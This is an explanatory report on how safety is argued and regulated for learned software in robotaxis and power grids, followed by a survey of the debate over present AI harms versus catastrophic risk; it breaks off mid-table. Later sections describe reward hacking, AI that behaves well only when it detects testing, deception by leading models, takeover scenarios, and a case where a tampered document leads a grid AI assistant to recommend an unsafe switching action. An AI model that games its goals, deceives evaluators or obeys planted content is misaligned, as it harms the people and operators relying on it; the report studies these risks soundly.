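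The method works well if a few kinds of situation cause most of the risk, but badly if the risk is spread thinly across many. If there were 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles, one would occur every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 200, nearly all different. Engineers who studied and fixed 100 kinds would remove only 1% of the danger. A company can't use the standard to determine which case it faces, and the search for unknown dangers has no natural end.

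UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman, who criticised the Cruise reports, led the writing of its first draft. A company might claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses, divide that into claims that the car detects the lights, waits, and gets correct answers from remote assistance agents, and attach evidence to each. Writing down the last claim would at least have prompted somebody to ask how often the agents are wrong. The standard also calls for measurements in service that show when an assumption no longer holds, and for an assessor independent of the developers.

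A safety case is an argument by people who want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although contractors had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that its preparation had suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. UL 4600 sets no required crash rate, so the result depends heavily on how thoroughly the assessor examines the case.

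ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, sets requirements for the learned component itself, which addresses a gap in the older vehicle standards. Developers have to specify what the training and test data must contain, such as particular lighting, weather and kinds of pedestrian, then show that the data meet that specification and watch for distribution shift in use. The document doesn't establish how much data is enough. If a network may miss at most one pedestrian in ten million encounters, the 3/*n* rule requires 30 million representative encounters without a miss, and someone has to verify the correct answer for each. The document is also a provisional specification, which ISO can issue before experts reach the agreement needed for a full standard.

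### A simple monitor around a complicated component

Engineers can also leave the learned component unproven and add a small conventional program, called a monitor, to check its output. The learned planner proposes a path, and the monitor checks it against a few fixed rules. If the path breaks a rule, the monitor triggers a safe fallback. Because the monitor is short, engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove mathematically that it follows its rules.

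One such rule could be that the car must always be able to stop before a stationary object ahead. At speed *v*, with response time *t* and braking *b*, it needs a distance of

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*)

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 22 metres to stop. If the gap falls below that and the planner isn't braking, the monitor brakes.

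The proof covers how the monitor responds to the distance it receives, not whether that distance is correct. If the learned perception software misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives data showing an empty road and approves the path. A separate radar with simpler processing gives better protection because it is less likely to make the same mistake, but it will sometimes cause the car to brake for a metal sign. In Tempe, Uber's car already had something close to an independent monitor, Volvo's emergency braking system, but that system was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

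A monitor also needs a fallback that is safe in the circumstances. Pulling over was unsafe in the Cruise incident. Braking hard for an obstacle is usually right, but not on a railway crossing.

Monitors suit power grids better than roads. The laws of electricity determine how power divides between lines, so a power flow check can reject a dangerous dispatch as long as its records of the grid are correct. There is no comparable equation for predicting whether a person at the kerb is about to step out. Tomorrow's electricity demand can't be calculated from physical laws either, so operators who use a load forecast need a fixed minimum reserve instead of a monitor.

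### Who has to show that a car is safe

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and they can sell them without NHTSA's approval. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA can step in later, usually through a recall, and some states require permits.

In his July 2026 *SAE ATS Keynote*, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described plans to fill the gap with tests of driving competence. Federal law requires the tests to be objective and repeatable. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and that Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a car complies. A consortium with SAE is to draft competency standards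 within its first year. NHTSA has also begun to update its 2017 voluntary guidance for automated cars.

A company needs NHTSA's permission in advance only if its vehicle doesn't meet an existing equipment standard. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls or mirrors, received an exemption on 30 July 2026. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the exemption covers 2,500 vehicles for two years and comes with extra federal oversight. A robotaxi built on an ordinary car can avoid the federal review that one without mirrors gets, even though the same kind of software error could occur in both.

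The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would require manufacturers to have a safety case before selling an automated car, but to give it to the government only "upon request", The Trucker reports. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "problematic" at a hearing covered by Smart Cities Dive. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) said the draft would allow commercial use without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". He seems right that a document no regulator routinely reads adds little outside scrutiny, although a company might still learn something by writing it. The House left the bill out of its main transport package, but that package contains a similar requirement for automated lorries, according to the Eno Center.

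European countries generally require vehicles to be approved before sale. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which examines and tests it. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, provide evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on its performance in service.

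The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules use safety cases instead of one fixed performance measure. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafts relied less on strict pass-fail tests than on safety management, safety cases and monitoring. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027.

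The UN rules on automated driving have the same text under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Morrison nevertheless called the rules "not nearly robust enough for US regulations", because they lack objective criteria. Richard Damm, who chaired the UN working party, told AFP that they were "not a compromise on safety". The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomed them but described them as a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

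Morrison has a point about judgement. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, and mutual recognition gives a manufacturer a reason to apply to the more lenient one. But fixed tests have a worse weakness for learned systems. A car that stops correctly for 100 staged school buses could still fail to stop for up to 3% of school buses, by the 3/*n* rule, and developers can train for the tests once they are public. The UN requirements for safety management and monitoring would also apply to later updates, and the school bus fault reached Waymo's cars through an update. Competency tests seem most useful as a minimum, alongside a safety case that somebody outside the company has examined.

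### Britain's driving test for software

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The UK government's June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes three regulatory stages. A vehicle type first needs technical approval, then an authorisation confirming that it can drive itself safely and legally. After that, a regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. The Act also provides for independent investigations. Ministers must assess each year how well the country's self-driving fleet has performed.

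The legal standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which the government considers higher than the standard of the average driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard. Carmakers and developers opposed anything higher, arguing that nobody had defined it or could measure it. The draft contains ten safety principles, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

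The government proposes to judge cars mainly by their behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. Two of its agencies have already adapted the method driving examiners use for people. The consultation assumes that if each car behaves carefully and competently, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers.

Good driving in a test is weaker evidence of safety elsewhere for software than for people. A driving examiner needs only about 40 minutes with a learner, because people who handle one situation sensibly will usually handle similar ones too. Waymo's cars handled thousands of ordinary junctions well, but some drove into closed freeway lanes. Later monitoring is therefore essential to the British scheme, and the quality of that monitoring will depend on how much data companies have to hand over.

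### Rules for AI in electricity and traffic control

The EU's AI Act treats some AI in infrastructure as high-risk, including safety components used to manage road traffic or supply electricity. Suppliers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, document the system and make human oversight possible. For this category, they check their own compliance instead of having an outside body check it.

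These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. National Law Review gives the new date for critical infrastructure as 2 December 2027. AI built into certain regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards before the duties begin. The delay is reasonable because a duty to be "robust" means little until someone defines how to measure it, but it leaves the high-risk duties unenforced for another year.

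The Act may reach fewer systems than its wording suggests. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle approval law, so "road traffic" here means systems such as traffic signal control, not robotaxis. A learned model that opened circuit breakers to protect a grid would almost certainly count as a safety component. A load forecast is harder to classify because its failure can contribute to a shortage, as in Winter Storm Elliott, but it only informs decisions that people and other software make.

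In North America, NERC's mandatory standards cover relays and the N-1 rule in detail, but set no accuracy requirement for load forecasts. New York's order requires AI uses to be listed, but not proven safe. The most specific American advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, is voluntary and covers AI in computers that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025.

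The agencies advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, log its inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to staff. They also recommend sending data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker can't reach the equipment through the AI system.

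Much of this is conventional safety engineering, with the AI system as one more part that can fail. The reliance on people is less convincing. The agencies expect staff who rely on AI to lose the skills they need when it fails, and the Autopilot crashes show how poorly people supervise a system that is usually right. An automatic threshold isn't subject to lapses of attention, but a bad forecast can look normal, so the threshold would have to respond to unusual weather inputs instead. The agencies let each operator choose its own thresholds, and they acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly written for office computing.

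### Four systems side by side

The table uses power steering as its example of a conventional car function. A learned load forecast gets the least outside review of the four, partly because reserves and staff can keep its errors from affecting customers.

| | Power steering | Robotaxi | Protective relay | Load forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written limits for each hazard | Written rules, plus behaviour learned from data | A short list of settings | Match future demand; no required accuracy in North America |
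| Testing | Deliberate faults, plus calculated hardware failure rates | Simulation, test tracks and supervised driving | Injected test currents, before use and every few years | Replays of past days, then daily comparison with demand |
| Fallback | Motor shuts off and the driver steers unaided | Car stops or pulls over, sometimes with remote assistance | Backup relays and neighbouring breakers | Staff corrections, reserves and, as a last resort, load shedding |
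| Updating | Rare, with retesting of affected parts | Every few weeks or months, across the fleet | New settings when the network changes | Regular retraining and frequent adjustment |
| Outside review | Recalls in the US, approval before sale in Europe | Recalls and state permits in the US, approval before use in Europe | Mandatory NERC standards and audits | Mostly after a serious shortage |

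## How present failures are weighed against catastrophic scenarios

People recovered from every power failure in the earlier sections, even the 2003 blackout, which was over in four days. The deaths in the car crashes can't be undone, but people could still investigate the crashes and change the software. Some AI researchers worry more about a disaster that would leave nobody able to make such corrections. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "existential risk" to mean the possibility of human extinction or an irreversible decline of humanity. These scenarios mostly involve AI far more capable than the software that drives a robotaxi or forecasts electricity demand.

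Regulators and researchers can't give every danger their full attention, so they have to decide what comes first. Five positions have serious defenders.

### Present harms first

The case for starting with present harms is that they have real victims and often known remedies. Crash records can show whether a safety measure reduces road deaths, and a company like Waymo can update its whole fleet within weeks. Nobody can run a comparable test on a remedy for a disaster that has never happened. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars".

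People who hold this view also argue that talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies. A company that warns about the power of its future products also advertises them, and rules for machines that don't exist yet cost it nothing today. Licences for powerful models could even keep smaller rivals out. Meanwhile, people whom today's systems injure or treat unfairly get less attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues on behalf of poorer countries that wealthy ones try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

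In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this line. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

Companies' interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. They also can't explain all the warnings. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google to speak openly about existential risk.

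### Catastrophe first

Uber rewrote its software after the Tempe crash, and PJM changed its forecasting after Winter Storm Elliott. Corrections like these are possible only if someone survives the failure, so those who put catastrophe first argue that efforts to prevent extinction have to work the first time.

Their best-known argument for taking such a disaster seriously comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, because intelligence doesn't determine what it is used for, and that the machine could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and wasn't switched off. In his example, an extremely capable AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes control of the world's resources, including those people need to live, even though it has no malice towards anyone.

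The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to justify preparing for it, as the title of *Big bang, low bar* suggests. Many researchers also don't consider the chance of an AI catastrophe tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

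Estimates such as 5% are informed opinions that nobody can check against a record of past cases. IIHS had such a record when it compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers.

### An expected-loss calculation

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of a loss by its size. Every number in the following example is invented.

A government has $1 billion to spend on one of two programmes. One improves the supervision of automated cars and power grids, and would prevent 1,000 deaths. The other tries to make a worldwide AI catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the programme removes a fraction *r* of that probability, and *N* lives are at stake, the expected number of lives saved is

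*p* × *r* × *N*

Suppose *p* is 1%, *r* is one in 10,000, and *N* is the 8 billion people alive today. The result is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 8 billion = 8,000 lives, eight times as many as the first programme saves. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumptions | *p* | *r* | *N* | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Catastrophe less likely | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 80 |
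| Programme less effective | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 800 |
| Catastrophe less likely, but 100 future people counted for each person alive | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 808 billion | 8,080 |
| The same, with each future person given 1% of the weight | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 16 billion | 160 |

*r* matters as much as *p*, although public debate concentrates on *p*. Even a reliable estimate that *p* is 5% would not show that $1 billion could reduce it. If nobody knows which research or rules would help, *r* may be close to zero. It is negative if the programme backfires, for example by giving powerful AI to a few organisations that then misuse it.

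The last two rows depend on a value judgment. Some philosophers think that preventing future people from existing is a loss comparable to killing people who are alive, while others think we owe much more to those already here. Prunkl and Whittlestone list this among the disagreements between AI researchers, along with whether to help the worst-off first.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no useful set of past cases, like the records an insurer uses to estimate the probability of a car crash, and no precise model, like the rules and cards a poker player uses to work out the odds. Personal estimates therefore often differ by orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold change in *p* is enough to reverse the decision in the table.

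They are right that the calculation can't settle a budget, but a government that doesn't calculate still has to spend the money on something. If it wants to save as many living people as possible and chooses the first programme, it is acting as if *p* × *r* were below one in 8 million. The calculation can also show two people where they disagree. They may be arguing about how likely a catastrophe is when they actually disagree about whether anyone can do anything about it.

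A higher total does not mean that one programme should get all the money. The first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the thousandth million, so it can make sense to fund both.

### Why some researchers reject the division

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities" in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, one concerned with near-term problems and the other with long-term ones, and wanted to bridge them. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels themselves cause trouble, because each combines four separate questions:

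- how advanced the AI is
- how far in the future its effects occur
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they are

The usual examples of near-term and long-term problems differ in technology, timing, certainty and scale. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian involves existing technology and an immediate, well-documented injury to one person, whereas a takeover by superintelligent AI involves future technology and a speculative harm to everyone. Other cases fall in between. If a fault in Itron's widely used forecasting software lowered several grid operators' forecasts on the coldest day of the year, the technology would already exist and the effect would be immediate, but the harm would be uncertain and potentially very large. Classifying this problem as near-term or long-term would reveal little about how much work it deserves.

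The labels also lead people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't require it to arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and practical it is to work on the problem now.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) connect the two sets of concerns more directly in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They argue that the harm today's AI does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a superintelligent machine.

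This position clears up some false disagreements, but money and staff are still short. A funder who scores every project on all four questions still has to decide how much certainty to give up for a chance of preventing something worse.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the wider changes in work and institutions that follow. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Safety requirements slow adoption even more where mistakes are dangerous.

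Self-driving cars improve through a loop in which better software allows more driving, which supplies data for better software. Developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed, and the process took more than two decades. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaZero used a similar loop, playing against itself, and learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours because losing a game does no harm.

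The two also argue that the market rewarded safety. Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Uber had to sell its driverless car unit and Cruise closed after losing its permits. The histories of Uber and Cruise support this, but four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, the fourth, has since expanded its robotaxi service. Faults can also spread quickly even when the cars are adopted slowly, as Waymo's school bus software release showed.

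Their explanation of why safety was rewarded gives more reason to worry about power grids than about cars. They contrast transport with social media, where regulators acted late partly because harms are hard to trace to a product. When a robotaxi hits someone, the car's operator is easy to identify. Harm from a bad load forecast is harder to trace, as with social media, because incident reports seldom identify the software.

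"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues something other than what its makers intended, a "speculative" risk. The paper does not rule out such a catastrophe, but says that its true probability may be zero and that research could reveal this. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The paper also argues that a machine foolish enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail at much simpler tasks long before anyone gave it power.

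That argument works less well against an AI that behaves well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can manage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to an earlier step in their reasoning, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still not follow the course of past technologies.

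The two added a qualification in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The two say that systems with weak defences, including power grids, hospitals and schools, will be "at real risk" from AI-assisted attacks. Slow adoption by grid operators therefore protects customers from the operators' own mistakes with AI, but not from attackers who use it.

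### A catastrophe built from smaller failures

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" route, a single extremely capable AI causes it abruptly, as in the paperclip example. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms weaken society over years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Greenhouse gases do damage in a similar way, through many minor emissions that add up.

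By 2040 in her illustration, AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, eliminated many jobs, made financial markets less stable and helped governments watch their citizens. Attackers can use a vast network of insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, people who no longer trust any source of news obstruct the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars, all without any machine trying to destroy humanity.

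Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid global spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with thresholds that give early warning.

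The first reply shows that a shock can spread quickly, but not that recovery would be impossible. The world recovered from the pandemic's disruption, and Spain restored power in 16 hours. Recovery from an attack on three continents would be much harder, partly because fewer neighbours could help, but a permanent collapse would also require most of the other failures in Kasirzadeh's scenario. The second reply depends on thresholds that nobody has yet identified, and she calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

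Narayanan and Kapoor also consider gradual damage to society extremely serious, but think it unlikely to be existential. Even so, the accumulative view gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about ordinary failures. A poorly defended grid is a present problem that could also make a future disaster worse.

### Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The first position includes the factual claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harm already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

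Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks from AI, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

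The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
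| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The 0.42-point drop in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

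*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from these results that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured how members of the public answered a survey after reading a few headlines once. They did not test how years of coverage affect people, or how legislators, funders and journalists divide their time. A ministry also has to divide a limited budget among risks, a constraint that participants did not face when rating them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

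People who fear a catastrophe may also win more public support by talking about present harms. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and messages about existential risk had the least.

### Is "long-range" still the right word?

Some forecasters now expect the kind of AI that worries them within about a year, although people often call catastrophic scenarios "long-range". On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers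 alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

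The new forecast depends heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), it found that a combined test score for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI's contribution would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

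Both inputs are uncertain. METR's overall figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the AI-driven pace would be 1.1 to 2.5 times the earlier rate. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the specific evidence for this.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They deserve credit for publishing the comparison. The slower pace is a reason to treat 2027 as a serious possibility rather than a fixed date.

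Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes them as saying this would hold even with "recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops better AI.

One forecast is mainly about what AI will be able to do and the other is about when it will change society, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and most grid operators could still be using their old forecasting software in 2035. The forecasts conflict mainly over whether such an AI could do great harm without being widely adopted. Cyberattacks suggest that it could, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept.

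"Long-range" is therefore a misleading term for the arrival of very capable AI, though it may still suit some of the effects. "Unprecedented" would be more accurate, because these scenarios, unlike robotaxi crashes, have no past cases. An earlier arrival makes precautions more urgent but leaves less time for research to produce results. In the calculation above, it could both raise *p* and lower *r*.

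### Where the two aims compete

Work on present failures and work on catastrophic risks compete most directly for people and money. An engineer who spends a year testing how robotaxis behave around school buses can't spend that year testing whether an advanced model deceives its developers. Legislators have limited time too. Some of this competition is weaker than it looks because the work requires different skills. A specialist in protective relays might not be much use in a laboratory that studies language models.

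Rules aimed at catastrophic scenarios can conflict with efforts to prevent present failures. Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence may want governments to license powerful models and ban the release of those that anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from, and they want defenders to have wide access to good AI tools. For a power grid, restrictions might keep a strong model from attackers but also from small utilities that could use it to find flaws in their own systems.

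Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best restricted ones. If so, restrictions mainly delay wide access to powerful models, and they help much more if utilities use the delay to repair their systems. A short delay combined with funding for repairs could satisfy both sides, but a permanent ban would not, because it would require ever stricter controls as powerful models became cheaper to build.

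Other measures are useful whichever forecast is right. Kapoor and Narayanan say both camps support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, although the US government has taken little concrete action on them.

Limits on what an AI system may do in a control room are another example. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical grid operator that uses an AI assistant to help diagnose problems. An attacker alters one of the documents the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe. A tired human operator approves it. The paper's recommended precautions include narrow permissions, human approval, a way to reverse actions and a safe fallback. These would also limit the damage from an ordinary error by today's software or from a more capable system acting against its operator's wishes. Human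 approval is the weakest of these precautions, because the operator in the example approved the unsafe action.

Incident reporting also serves both aims. It shows regulators which present failures are common, and it could reveal early signs of something worse, such as an AI system exceeding its permissions without causing harm. Finding those signs would require companies to report near misses as well as injuries and blackouts. The EU's AI Act requires some incident reports, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this requirement has important gaps. It cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and argues that similar ones could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind.

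Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor each sector and share what they find, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. In the United States, NHTSA already collects reports on cars, and NERC collects them on grids. But if the same language model advised robotaxi staff and grid operators and made the same kind of mistake for both, the connection would probably not appear in either body's reports.

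## What failures in cars and grids can teach about more capable AI

Incident reports from cars and grids can help prevent a catastrophe only if more capable AI would fail in some of the same ways. Some researchers think it would, and treat AI as another complicated technology that decades of accident research apply to. Others think a system that can plan and deceive would violate the assumptions behind that research.

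### Five problems from 2016

In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to talk about ordinary machine learning instead. They set the extreme scenarios aside because these could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They described five problems that researchers could already study, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

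- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to decide which stray objects are rubbish, but can't ask someone about each one.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distribution shift:** it uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office.

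The paper also describes a hypothetical AI agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power. Engineers can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb when it gets too close to the ground, but a grid can fail in too many ways for them to write a rule for each.

Of the five problems, distribution shift is the one with the most evidence from failures in cars and grids. As the paper warned, the errors it causes can be silent, like the one in PJM's forecast during Winter Storm Elliott.

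One remedy the paper discusses is to give rare training examples more weight. If very cold hours make up 0.1% of the training data but 5% of the hours in which the model is used, each one counts 50 times. Three years of hourly data would include only about 26 such hours, so the model would rely heavily on them. The method could not have fixed PJM's forecast, because there were no comparably cold hours to reweight. It also assumes that the same weather still leads to the same demand, which stops being true when homes switch to heat pumps.

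Cars and grids provide hardly any evidence of reward hacking. No well-documented crash or blackout clearly involved software that had found a loophole in its goal.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real products. They treated testing on public roads as a form of exploration, and looked at Uber's crash in Tempe and a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Both cases had a human safeguard. Uber's managers could check how operators behaved but rarely did, and the Tesla driver could override Autopilot but relied too much on the car.

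Their example of scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, which a Texas cancer hospital spent $62 million trying to use. Watson learned from guidelines and published studies, not patient records. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines after a new drug won approval on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Their example of side effects was a lawsuit over private viewing records that Netflix had exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations. A company's decision caused that harm, not an action by an AI agent.

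Raji and Dobbe conclude that a technical malfunction alone seldom causes real failures. They chose a handful of cases to fit the problems, so their evidence shows that poor management can defeat a technical safeguard but not how often this happens. They also overstate the Tempe finding by writing that the NTSB named Uber's safety culture as the official cause. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and linked the culture to contributing causes. Raji and Dobbe's main point still seems right, and it also applies to more capable AI, because an off switch is little use if nobody is ready to press it.

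### Cummings's lessons from self-driving cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew five lessons from automated cars in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She offers the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker" in a set of slides, *Deploying AI*.

| Lesson | Main example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
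| Coding errors replace drivers' errors | Four crashes, including a driverless car that hit a sign and a lorry that hit a concrete barrier | Individual crashes |
| Failures are hard to predict | Sudden braking for no obvious reason, with 758 complaints about two Tesla models | Customer complaints |
| Estimating probabilities is not the same as judgement | A Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn because it expected an oncoming car to turn | One reconstructed crash |
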